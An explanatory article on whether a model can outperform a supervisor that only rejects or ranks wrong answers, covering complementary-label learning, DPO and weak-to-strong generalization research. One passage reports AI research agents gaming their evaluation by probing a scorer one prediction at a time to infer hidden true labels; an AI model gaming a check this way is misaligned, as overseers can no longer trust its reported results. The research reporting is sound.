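# Can a model outgrow a supervisor who can only reject or rank wrong answers?

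## What the supervisor can say, and what it means to go past the supervisor

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a model learns from questions that someone has already answered. The model is called the student, and the person, panel or model whose judgements it learns from is called the supervisor. This usually assumes that the supervisor can supply the right answers. On hard questions, the supervisor may be unable to do this but still able to tell that a proposed answer is wrong, or that one wrong answer is worse than another. Researchers have asked how much a student can learn from such judgements, and whether it can become more accurate than its supervisor.

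Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give a medical example. A cardiologist cannot name the disease in a difficult case, but can say with confidence that it is not cardiovascular. Suppose the case comes as a multiple-choice question with four candidate diagnoses: a heart-valve disorder, a lung tumour, an autoimmune disease and a thyroid disorder. The cardiologist rules out the heart-valve disorder but cannot choose among the other three. An ordinary label names the correct option, while the cardiologist has given a complementary label, which names an incorrect one. Yin and colleagues argue that complementary labels will matter more as problems get harder, because experts specialize ever more narrowly and more questions fall outside what any one person can check.

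If a student learns from thousands of these labels and then names the right disease more often than the cardiologist could, the extra accuracy may come from labels on similar cases or from medical text the student learned from before the labelling began. How much either source can help depends on what the supervisor can do.

### Producing, rejecting and ordering

A supervisor can *produce* if it supplies the right answer when given only the question. It can *reject* if it recognizes wrong answers to the question as wrong and also accepts right ones. Without the second condition, a supervisor could qualify by rejecting everything. It can *order* if it picks out the less wrong of two wrong answers.

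To rank wrong answers, a supervisor needs some measure of how far each one is from the truth. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) compare path lengths when the task is to find the shortest route through a network, so if the shortest path has length 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than a path of length 11. For a puzzle with three blanks they count the blanks filled correctly, and for a written biography they take the share of its factual claims that Wikipedia passages support. They acknowledge that these measures are imperfect stand-ins. Some pairs of wrong answers can't be ranked, such as Sydney and Melbourne as the capital of Australia.

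These abilities partly imply one another. Someone who can produce the single right answer can reject all the others by comparison. A supervisor who can reject every wrong option on a short list can also find the right one by elimination. This doesn't work for free-text answers. A theorem has endless wrong proofs, so rejecting them one at a time never leaves only the right ones. Ranking implies less. A person can compare paths of length 8 and 11 by adding up the steps, and may not know that a path of length 5 exists. The comparison doesn't even show that the path of length 8 is wrong. Whether real people and models find rejecting easier than producing is a separate, empirical question.

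### From a judgement to a change in the model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that shifts the probabilities towards some kinds of answer. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model questions with good answers and raise the probability of each answer. A supervisor who can only reject answers cannot train a model this way, because they have no good answer for it to copy.

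In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, receives a number called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to generate answers like the ones that scored well. A rejection can be expressed directly as a reward of 0 or −1. Rankings take one more step, in which a rater compares two answers to the same question and the result is recorded as a preference pair, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. "Rejected" here means only that the answer lost the comparison, so both answers may be wrong, or both right.

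The classic way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes it, developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, while a penalty keeps it close to where it began. The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b as σ(r(a) − r(b)). Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 for answer a gives 73%.

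Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model, which they named direct preference optimization, or DPO. They start from a known result. If a model maximizes reward under the penalty, the best probability for each answer is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Turned round, the equation gives the reward of an answer as β·log(new probability / old probability), plus a term that depends on the question alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the model's own probabilities:

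loss = −log σ( β·log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β·log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

In this formula, π is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy made before training. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, and the steps are largest for pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order.

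DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Doubling the chosen answer's probability and halving the rejected one's widens this gap by log 4. Halving the chosen answer's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth widens it by the same amount, so DPO treats the two outcomes as equally good. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair. If both answers in the pair are wrong, the right answer may gain probability this way, but so may another wrong answer.

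### Four yardsticks

A claim that a student surpassed its supervisor is incomplete unless it specifies which score the student beat. The most obvious choice is the supervisor's *unaided score*, its accuracy when it answers the questions itself. This is also the easiest score to beat, because the problem assumes a supervisor who answers badly. For example, a student needs to know very little medicine to outscore a cardiologist on diseases outside cardiology.

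A fairer comparison lets the supervisor use the ability that generated the training signal. The supervisor considers every option in turn, rejects those it can, and guesses among the rest. Its score under this procedure is the *elimination score*. A student that beats the unaided score but not the elimination score has learned only what the supervisor could have worked out by going through the options. On multiple-choice tests the two scores may be the same, since many people eliminate options without being told to.

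If many supervisors contributed judgements, the student should also be compared with the *panel score*, which is the score from pooling their judgements by majority vote or by merging their exclusions. A panel can score much higher than one supervisor. Suppose a question has one right option and three wrong ones, and three supervisors each rule out a different wrong option. Each supervisor alone would have to guess among three options, but merging their exclusions leaves only the right answer.

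A model can surpass every one of its supervisors solely by pooling their answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. When the models almost always played their most probable move, those trained on the two weaker groups reached a rating of about 1,500, above every player in their training data. The model trained on the 1,500 group did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues explain the gains as an implicit majority vote, because players make different blunders and the most popular move is therefore often better than the move any one of them would choose. They also prove that, in their idealized setting, a model that reproduces the mixture of players exactly, without favouring the popular moves, can never beat the best player. The same explanation applies to a single supervisor whose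 errors are random, because many noisy answers from one source can be pooled in the same way.

The remaining yardstick is the student's *starting score*, its accuracy before the supervisor's judgements had any effect. Large pretrained models often start well ahead of the supervisor. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a case in which the choice of yardstick changes the conclusion. A 1-billion-parameter supervisor averaged 43.1% on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks. The 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before any fine-tuning, 74.7% after fine-tuning on a random selection of the supervisor's labels, and 81.2% after fine-tuning on true labels. The student trained on the supervisor's labels had covered 83% of the distance from the supervisor's score to the true-label score, but only 12% of the distance from its own starting score, because nearly all of its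 lead over the supervisor existed before fine-tuning.

### What one exclusion is worth

Elimination scores are simple to calculate when every rejection is correct. With K options, a supervisor who excludes m wrong ones and guesses among the rest is right with probability 1/(K − m). For a question with four options, and no other clue to the answer:

| Wrong options excluded | Options left | Elimination score | Information from the latest exclusion | Information so far |
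|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 25% | none | 0 bits |
| 1 | 3 | 33% | 0.415 bits | 0.415 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.585 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 1 bit | 2 bits |

A student that scores 45% has therefore gone past a supervisor who can exclude one option per question, but not a supervisor who can exclude two. No student can go past a supervisor who can exclude three, because those rejections identify the right answer to every question, even if the supervisor has never produced an answer itself.

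A student should be judged against everything the supervisor is able to exclude, which may be more than the training data record. If the supervisor could exclude two options per question but wrote down only one, a student at 45% has done better than the labels but not better than the supervisor. The cardiologist also scores higher than the figure in the second row of the table if they can recognize a heart disease when it is the answer. With four equally common diagnoses, that happens in one case in four. In the other cases, they guess among three options and are right a third of the time, so their total is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3, or 50%.

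The bits in the table measure how much each exclusion reduces uncertainty about the answer. When all K options look equally likely, an ordinary label supplies log₂K bits, and a first exclusion supplies log₂(K/(K − 1)). With four options, the label supplies 2 bits and the first exclusion 0.415, about a fifth as much. Later exclusions supply more because each removes a larger share of the remaining options, and three exclusions together supply the full 2 bits. Yin and colleagues likewise state that K − 1 different complementary labels on a question are equivalent to one ordinary label.

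Ruling out one answer gives much less information as the list of options grows. With 1,000 options it provides log₂(1000/999), or 0.0014 bits, against nearly 10 bits for an ordinary label. It provides even less on open-ended questions, which can have millions of possible answers. These figures apply only if the student starts with equal probability on every option. If it had put 90% of its probability on the answer that the supervisor rejects, the rejection provides log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits, however long the list. A rejection gives more information the more probability the student had put on the rejected answer, and almost none if the student would never have given that answer.

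### Weak-to-strong generalization

Most experiments on language models that outdo their supervisors build on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), which a team at OpenAI first released in 2023. The team wanted to know what will happen when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They could not test this directly, so they used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one, the student, to stand in for the superhuman model. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels and had it label new questions, some of them incorrectly. Then they fine-tuned one copy of the large model on those labels and, for comparison, another on the true ones. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student is more accurate than the labels it learned from.

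Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has closed half the gap, so PGR is 0.5. The formula measures the student's gain over the supervisor and ignores the student's score before training, so PGR can be high even when training did very little.

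Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting that Burns and colleagues tried, but the margins varied widely. On 22 language-classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label, raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) for the widest gap in model size from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but passed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were poorest in reward modelling, where students predicted which of two chatbot answers a person preferred and usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

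Burns and colleagues' explanation is elicitation, meaning that the large model already learned the relevant skill in pretraining and the labels mainly indicate which skill to apply. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) give an example in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. They asked a small model, Falcon 7B, to answer in the voice of a pirate, and it said, wrongly, that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. They then asked GPT-3.5 the same question, with some of the small model's pirate answers as examples. GPT-3.5 kept the pirate voice but drew on its own knowledge to answer that Paul Newman played the part. In their analysis, fine-tuning the large model directly on the small model's answers works less well, because the large model also learns the mistakes.

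Evidence from pretraining supports this. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 saved stages of one model's pretraining and 317 of another's as students, and smaller models from the same families as supervisors. Students from the earliest stages failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones did, and then their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. In the accompanying mathematical model, pretraining brings the student to a region where the truth influences its training more than the supervisor's systematic bias does, but its remaining error still has a floor that grows with the square of that bias.

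More labels do not remove that limit and can make the results worse. Burns and colleagues saw their students begin to copy the supervisor's errors before finishing one pass through the data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a simple case, linear regression in which student and supervisor have the same capacity. The student can still outperform the supervisor with an intermediate number of labels, but it loses that advantage with too many. Greater capacity is therefore not strictly necessary for outperforming a supervisor, although the language-model results depend heavily on it.

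Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to learn less from the supervisor, and more selectively. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations which of the supervisor's labels are correct, then keep only the most trustworthy. In the case described above, this raised the student's score from 73.8% to 80.9%, almost as high as with true labels. However, training the filter requires true labels for a related set of questions. Other methods, which *Allspark* (2026) surveys, pass on only how training changed a weak model, not the model's whole way of answering.

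In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The researchers themselves had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97. However, the agents could have their predictions scored against the true labels as often as they liked, and a real weak supervisor could not provide such scores. Some agents exploited this, for instance by changing one prediction at a time and inferring the true label from the change in score. The best method carried over to new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training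 system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They tested only one idea there, with a simple scoring method, so this is weak evidence against the approach, but it does suggest that the 0.97 result reflects a particular pair of small models more than the general problem.

In the standard version of these experiments, the supervisor always gives an answer, and some of its answers are false. A careful cardiologist's rejections are nearly all true, but each leaves most of the possible answers open. This difference disappears when there are only two options, because rejecting one amounts to choosing the other. Burns and colleagues converted all 22 of their language tasks to this format. With three or more options, a student trained on noisy ordinary labels has to work out which labels are false. A student trained on complementary labels, which identify wrong answers, can believe them all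 but still has to find the right answer among the options that nobody has ruled out.

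## How a correct classifier is learned from labels that name a wrong option

A student that sees only wrong options can still find the right one, because the labels leave it out. To use this clue, the student has to know how the supervisor chooses which wrong option to name. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the problem and solved it for the simplest rule, uniform exclusion, in which the supervisor names each wrong option with equal probability and never names the right one.

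Developers can enforce the rule by choosing the option themselves. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2019) explains that developers can pick one option at random and ask the supervisor whether it is right. If the answer is no, that option becomes the complementary label. If the answer is yes, the developers have an ordinary label, which they can keep, or discard if they want to study learning from complementary labels alone.

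### From exclusions back to probabilities

Take a group of cases that look alike to the student, such as scans with the same visible features. Let p(k) be the probability that option k is right for a case in this group, and q(k) the probability that the complementary label names k. With K options, the link between them takes three steps:

1. The label can name k only when k is wrong, which has probability 1 − p(k).
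2. When k is wrong, it is one of K − 1 wrong options, so the label names it with probability 1/(K − 1).
3. Multiplying the two gives q(k) = (1 − p(k))/(K − 1), and solving for p(k) gives the recovery formula:

p(k) = 1 − (K − 1) · q(k)

With the four diagnoses from the cardiologist example, K − 1 is 3. Suppose the labels in one group of cases exclude the four with these frequencies:

| Diagnosis | Share of labels that exclude it | Probability that it is right |
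|---|---|---|
| Lung tumour | 0.05 | 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85 |
| Heart-valve disorder | 0.30 | 1 − 3 × 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Thyroid disorder | 0.32 | 1 − 3 × 0.32 = 0.04 |
| Autoimmune disease | 0.33 | 1 − 3 × 0.33 = 0.01 |

The lung tumour is the likely answer because the labels rarely exclude it. A student that only needs the best guess can skip the formula and choose the option the labels name least often. If the labels name any option more than 1/3 of the time, the formula gives that option a negative probability, which means either there are too few labels or the supervisor is not choosing uniformly.

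### Why the student has to pool

The formula takes frequencies as input, but each case usually has only one label. Applied to a single label, it gives the excluded option 1 − 3 = −2 and each of the others 1. These values add up to one, but they are not probabilities, since one of them is negative. They become useful when the student averages them over many similar cases. If the cases share one right answer, that option gets 1 every time, while a wrong option gets −2 in a third of the cases and 1 in the rest, which averages to zero.

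The more options there are, the more labeled cases this takes. In a group of four-option cases with the same right answer, ten labels give a 95% chance that the labels have named every wrong option at least once, leaving only the right one. The same chance takes about 45 labels with ten options and about 750 with 100.

*Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates* (Lin and Lin, 2022) gives the most literal example of this pooling. For a new image, one of its methods finds the most similar training images, estimates how often their labels exclude each class, and picks the class with the lowest estimate. On a set of cursive Japanese characters, this simple method beat all the neural networks tested. A neural network pools labels less visibly. It fits one set of weights to all the training images, so images with similar features get similar predictions, which their labels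 jointly shape.

Pooling labels causes errors when it mixes examples with different answers. Mixup, a common training technique, blends pairs of images and their labels, but a label that correctly rules out an option for one image may rule out the right answer for the other. Mai and Lin (2025), in *Intra-Cluster Mixup*, found that these false exclusions harm the student. Accuracy rose substantially when they blended only images from the same cluster, so that similar images shared labels.

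### A loss that needs no right answers

Neural networks learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the label. A standard choice is cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the student gives to the right option. The average loss over all cases is the risk. The student cannot calculate the risk without the right answers, but it can estimate it from complementary labels. The 2017 paper showed how for a few losses with a special symmetry, which cross-entropy lacks. In 2019, Ishida and colleagues extended the method to any loss:

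estimated loss = (sum of the losses on all K options) − (K − 1) · (loss on the excluded option)

Here the loss on an option is the loss the student would incur if that option were right. The estimator applies the recovery formula to one label at a time. With four options, it adds the losses on the three options that the label doesn't exclude and subtracts twice the loss on the excluded one.

Suppose option A is right, and the student gives the four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The true loss is −log 0.70, or 0.36, using natural logarithms. The estimate depends on which wrong option the label happens to exclude:

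| Excluded option | Student's probability for it | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.20 | 3.58 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.02 | −3.33 |

None of the three estimates is close to 0.36, but their average is exactly 0.36. The labels exclude B, C and D equally often, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors cancel over many cases.

The estimator is much simpler when it only counts mistakes. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (Chou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the student's error rate equals K − 1 times the rate at which its answer matches the excluded option. If a student picks the excluded option on 5% of new four-option questions, its error rate is about 15%. Developers can therefore measure accuracy, compare training settings and decide when to stop training without knowing any right answers. However, the estimate is noisier. On 1,000 such questions, its standard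 error is about 2 percentage points, roughly twice as large as with ordinary labels.

Ishida and colleagues used the unbiased estimate to prove in 2017 that, as the number of complementary labels grows, the student's risk approaches the lowest risk that any classifier in its model class can reach. A model class is everything a given design can represent, such as all linear models. With enough data, a student that is never told a right answer does as well as it would with unlimited ordinary labels. The proof assumes that training finds the classifier with the lowest estimated risk.

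The guarantee holds for any number of options, but more options require more data. For linear models, the gap to the best classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. No method could improve on this rate without further strong assumptions. One term in the bound is also proportional to K − 1, where K is the number of options. Keeping that term constant takes (K − 1)² times as many labels as in a two-option problem, where ruling out one option identifies the correct one. That is 81 times as many for ten options and 9,801 times as many for 100. These figures come from an upper bound, so the actual requirement may be lower.

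### Why flexible networks overfit

A true cross-entropy loss is never negative, but the estimate can be, as the −3.33 in the table shows. The estimate has no lower limit, so the student can keep reducing it by pushing the excluded option's probability towards zero, even if it learns nothing about which of the other options is right. If the same image appeared many times with different exclusions, the high estimates would offset the low ones, but in a real training set each image keeps its one label. A flexible network can therefore overfit by memorizing each image's label, which lowers the estimated risk without improving its predictions on new images.

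Ishida and colleagues observed this in 2019 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The estimated risk of a linear model fell below zero after about 100 passes through the training data. The model's accuracy on new images peaked around the same time and then declined. For a more flexible network, the estimate turned negative much sooner and accuracy dropped sharply.

Chou and colleagues tested whether the fixed labels caused the estimated risk to become negative. They trained networks with the same estimator but drew a new wrong option for every image on each pass. The estimated risk then fluctuated without staying negative, whereas with fixed labels it fell far below zero. This identified the fixed labels as the cause, but redrawing is not a usable remedy because it requires the true labels. They also examined the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the network's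 weights. The estimator's gradient matched the one from ordinary labels when averaged over all possible wrong options, but for a single fixed wrong option it usually pointed in a very different direction.

In 2019, Ishida and colleagues proposed two corrections to the estimator. Both split the estimated risk into one part for each class, none of which could be negative with ordinary labels. The first correction counts a negative part as zero, so the student gains nothing by lowering it further. The second is more aggressive and reverses the training step whenever a part becomes negative, which undoes some of the overfitting. Both make the estimate biased during training, but developers can still use the original estimator to check the result.

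Chou and colleagues stop using the estimator as a training objective and penalize only the probability p that the student gives to the excluded option. One such loss, already used in earlier work, is −log(1 − p). It is never negative, and when p is 0.02 it is only 0.02, so there is little to gain by lowering it further. When p is 0.90, the loss is 2.3. Under uniform exclusion with K options, the probability that the label names this option is (1 − p)/(K − 1), so minimizing the loss makes the observed labels as probable as possible.

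This loss is a biased estimate of the cross-entropy risk, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the variance of its gradients was about 9,000 times smaller than with the unbiased estimator. Accuracy improved accordingly. A DenseNet network reached 29% with the unbiased estimator, 34% when negative parts counted as zero, 41% with reversed steps and 54% with the new loss. Another network, ResNet, reached 11% with the unbiased estimator, barely better than guessing, and 47% with the new loss.

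A guarantee is still possible without the unbiased estimator. Lin and Lin prove that a student's error rate goes to zero as its estimates of the exclusion probabilities become exact, provided each input has one definite right answer. Their result covers the new loss as a special case. They leave the error bound open for noisier inputs, where even a perfect model would sometimes be wrong.

### How close the student comes to ordinary labels

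Most research on uniform exclusion uses the same four image sets, each with ten classes. A computer generates the complementary labels from the true ones, so they follow the uniform rule exactly. *Learning from Stochastic Labels* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows an approximate comparison with ordinary labels. In its scheme, an annotator sees a random selection of the classes and either picks the right one or answers "None". When the selection contains eight of the ten classes, 80% of the images receive their true label, and each "None" leaves only two candidates.

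| Image set, ten classes | One exclusion per image, best result of Chou and colleagues | Mostly true labels, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.7% | 99.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.6% | 91.6% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (cursive Japanese) | 76.4% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 54.6% | 86.1% |

The two studies trained their networks differently, which may account for part of the gap. Still, the pattern is plausible. The loss is small for digits, where images of the same class look alike and are easy to pool, and large for photographs, where two pictures of a dog may have little in common.

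Ishida and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in 2017, using small data sets and a very small network. They trained one model on ordinary labels and another on K − 1 times as many complementary labels, where K is the number of classes, reasoning that ruling out K − 1 classes is equivalent to naming the right one. On three classes of simulated waveforms, the models were about equally accurate, at 85% and 86%. On ten classes of handwritten digits from the USPS set, accuracy was 44% with ordinary labels and only 29% with complementary ones. A model trained on both kinds reached 59%, so the complementary labels added a good deal to the few ordinary ones.

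With ten classes, nine different exclusions give as much information as one ordinary label only if they all concern the same image. Spread over nine images, each exclusion provides at most 0.15 bits, and the nine together provide at most 1.4 bits, compared with 3.3 for one ordinary label. This gap grows with the number of classes.

Uniform exclusion becomes nearly useless when there are many classes. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, trained the same type of network on four image sets, with one uniform exclusion per image:

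| Classes | Training images | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 65.0% | 10% |
| 20 | 50,000 | 20.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 5.5% | 1% |
| 200 | 100,000 | 4.0% | 0.5% |

The 100-class set has 500 training images per class. Even if all 500 looked identical, they would fall short of the roughly 750 labels the student needs to rule out every wrong option with 95% confidence. The images vary widely, so the student has far fewer comparable cases to pool. Mai and colleagues got much better results by concentrating the exclusions on a few options instead of spreading them uniformly. Methods or training setups have improved since 2020, as the 65% accuracy on ten classes shows, but no method in their comparison exceeded 6% on 100 classes under uniform exclusion.

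### Several exclusions per item

A supervisor who can rule out one option can often rule out more. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), a survey, accordingly divides the field into learning from single and from multiple complementary labels. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, adapted the unbiased estimator to the case where the supervisor excludes a random set of s wrong options:

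estimated loss = (sum of the losses on the remaining options) − ((K − 1 − s)/s) · (sum of the losses on the excluded options)

With one exclusion, this is the earlier estimator. With K − 1 exclusions, the negative term disappears and only the loss on the right option remains, as in ordinary training. For four options, the multiplier on the excluded losses falls from 2 to 1/2 to 0 as the number of exclusions, s, rises from one to three, so the estimate is less prone to the increasingly negative values that cause overfitting.

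Developers could instead split each set into separate single labels and use an existing method. Feng and colleagues argue that this dilutes the information. If a supervisor excludes two of four options, two candidates remain. Treated separately, each exclusion leaves three, and the training data no longer show that both apply to the same item. The split labels also no longer follow the distribution that the single-label guarantee assumes.

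Their most accurate methods again avoid the unbiased estimator. One uses −log of the total probability on the options that remain, which extends the single-exclusion loss described above. On the ten-class set of Japanese characters, a small neural network trained this way improved steadily as the number of exclusions per image rose:

| Exclusions per image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
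| Accuracy | 77.1% | 82.4% | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.3% | 91.2% |

The early exclusions on an image help the student most, because a student that pools across images can already learn much of what later exclusions would add from similar cases. For someone answering a single question by elimination, by contrast, the last exclusion is the most valuable. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues' student models reached 76% accuracy when the labels excluded random sets averaging about half of the classes.

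Another way to collect these labels is to ask about several options at once. In *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026), the supervisor says whether the right answer is in a randomly chosen set. A "no" excludes the whole set, while a "yes" excludes everything outside it, so the student can learn from either reply. Wei and colleagues require more of the annotator, who must pick out the right class whenever it is shown. When only three of ten classes are shown, 30% of images get a true label and the rest get three exclusions each. Students trained on these labels reached 75% on CIFAR-10.

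### Who could supply uniform exclusions

A supervisor who follows the uniform rule must be able to reject any wrong option that comes up, and must never reject the right one. Their elimination score is therefore 100%, so a student can surpass only the recorded labels, not the supervisor. A person who is told one wrong class out of ten has an 11% chance of guessing the right one, but the student models trained by Mai and colleagues reached 65% on new images with no exclusions. In this setting, a single supervisor benefits by doing less work, answering one yes-or-no question per item instead of up to nine.

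A panel can satisfy the uniform rule even if each member's knowledge is narrow. Suppose each of the four diagnoses has one specialist, who can tell only whether that diagnosis is correct. If the developers send each case to one specialist at random and keep the rejections, each wrong diagnosis is equally likely to be the excluded one. The student then receives the same kind of data as it would from a supervisor who can reject any wrong diagnosis, and with enough cases it can become more accurate than any of the specialists. If a single cardiologist reviews every case instead, the labels exclude only the heart-valve disorder, and the student can't learn which of the other three diagnoses is right, however many labels it gets.

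## When the right answer can be recovered, and when it cannot

Most supervisors rule out some options more readily than others, which puts them somewhere between the cardiologist, who only ever rules out the heart-valve disorder, and a supervisor who follows the uniform rule. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an annotator who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs and so tends to answer "not a monkey" when shown a meerkat. A student can learn from such habits if they vary with the right answer.

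### The transition matrix

A transition matrix is a table of these habits. It has a row for each option that could be right and a column for each option that the label could name as wrong. The entry Q(i, j) is the probability that the label excludes option j when option i is right. Each row adds up to one, and the diagonal is zero if the supervisor never rejects a right answer. Under the uniform rule with four options, every entry off the diagonal is 1/3. The cardiologist's matrix needs an extra column, for cases where they exclude nothing:

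| Right answer | Heart valve | Lung | Autoimmune | Thyroid | No exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-valve disorder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lung tumour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoimmune disease | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thyroid disorder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single table can describe a supervisor only if the chance of excluding each answer depends on the right answer and not on the particular item. For example, a blurred scan of a lung tumour and a textbook scan of one must have the same chance of being labelled "not a thyroid disorder". This is a strong assumption, but most of the theory relies on it.

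Under this assumption, the probability that the label excludes option j is a weighted sum over the possible right answers:

q(j) = p(1)·Q(1, j) + p(2)·Q(2, j) + … + p(K)·Q(K, j)

The labels give the q values, from which the student must recover the p values. With K options, this means solving K equations in K unknowns. If the matrix is invertible, the equations have exactly one solution, and the uniform recovery formula is a special case of it. Yu and colleagues prove that with an invertible matrix and unlimited data, the classifier that best predicts the exclusions is also the best classifier for the right answers. The theorem assumes that the matrix is known and that the student is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

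During training, the student's network outputs a probability for each option as usual. A final layer multiplies these probabilities by the matrix to get predicted exclusion probabilities, and the loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the label. Developers remove the layer after training. The method does not require inverting the matrix, and its loss cannot become negative, unlike the unbiased estimator's loss.

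### Equal, distinct and independent rows

The student needs every row to be different, but often doesn't need the matrix to be invertible. If two rows are equal, the supervisor behaves the same way whichever of the two options is right, so no method or quantity of labels can separate them. The cardiologist's last three diagnoses can't be separated for this reason.

A matrix can have four different rows and still not be invertible. Suppose four options form two pairs of close rivals, A with B and C with D, and the supervisor rules out the right answer's rival half of the time:

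| Right answer | Excludes A | Excludes B | Excludes C | Excludes D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first two rows add up to 0.5 in every column, and so do the last two. The rows are therefore linearly dependent, so the matrix has no inverse.

If all the cases that look alike to the student have the same right answer, this does no harm. Their exclusion frequencies approach one of the four rows, and the student picks the option whose row matches. The trouble starts when cases that look alike have different answers, either because the question is ambiguous or because the student can't see what distinguishes them. Two quite different mixtures can then produce identical labels:

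| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mixture of right answers | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second mixture of right answers | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Exclusion frequencies, either mixture | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.275 |

The best guess is A for the first mixture and C for the second, so the student cannot even find the most likely answer. It can work out how much more likely A is than B, and C than D, but not how likely the first pair is compared with the second, because half of the labels exclude A or B whatever the answer is.

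This ambiguity disappears when the rows are independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Different mixtures of right answers then produce different exclusion frequencies, so the student can recover all the probabilities.

*Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) proves that distinct rows are enough to recover the right answer when the student knows the matrix, each item has one definite answer, and the student can represent the true classifier. In the paper's example, a signal with only two values identifies three classes. The first class produces the first value 10% of the time, the second class 50% and the third 90%, so a student that can estimate this frequency for a type of item can identify its class. But if the items were an even mixture of the first and third classes, they would also produce the first value 50% of the time, and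 the student could not distinguish them from the second class.

The distance between rows affects how well this works in practice. Lin and Lin measure this distance by adding up the absolute differences between two rows, and their bound on the student's error rate is inversely proportional to the smallest distance in the matrix. Every pair of rows is 1 apart in the singular matrix above, but only 2/3 apart in the uniform matrix for four options, which is invertible. The singular matrix therefore gives the better guarantee when each item has one definite answer.

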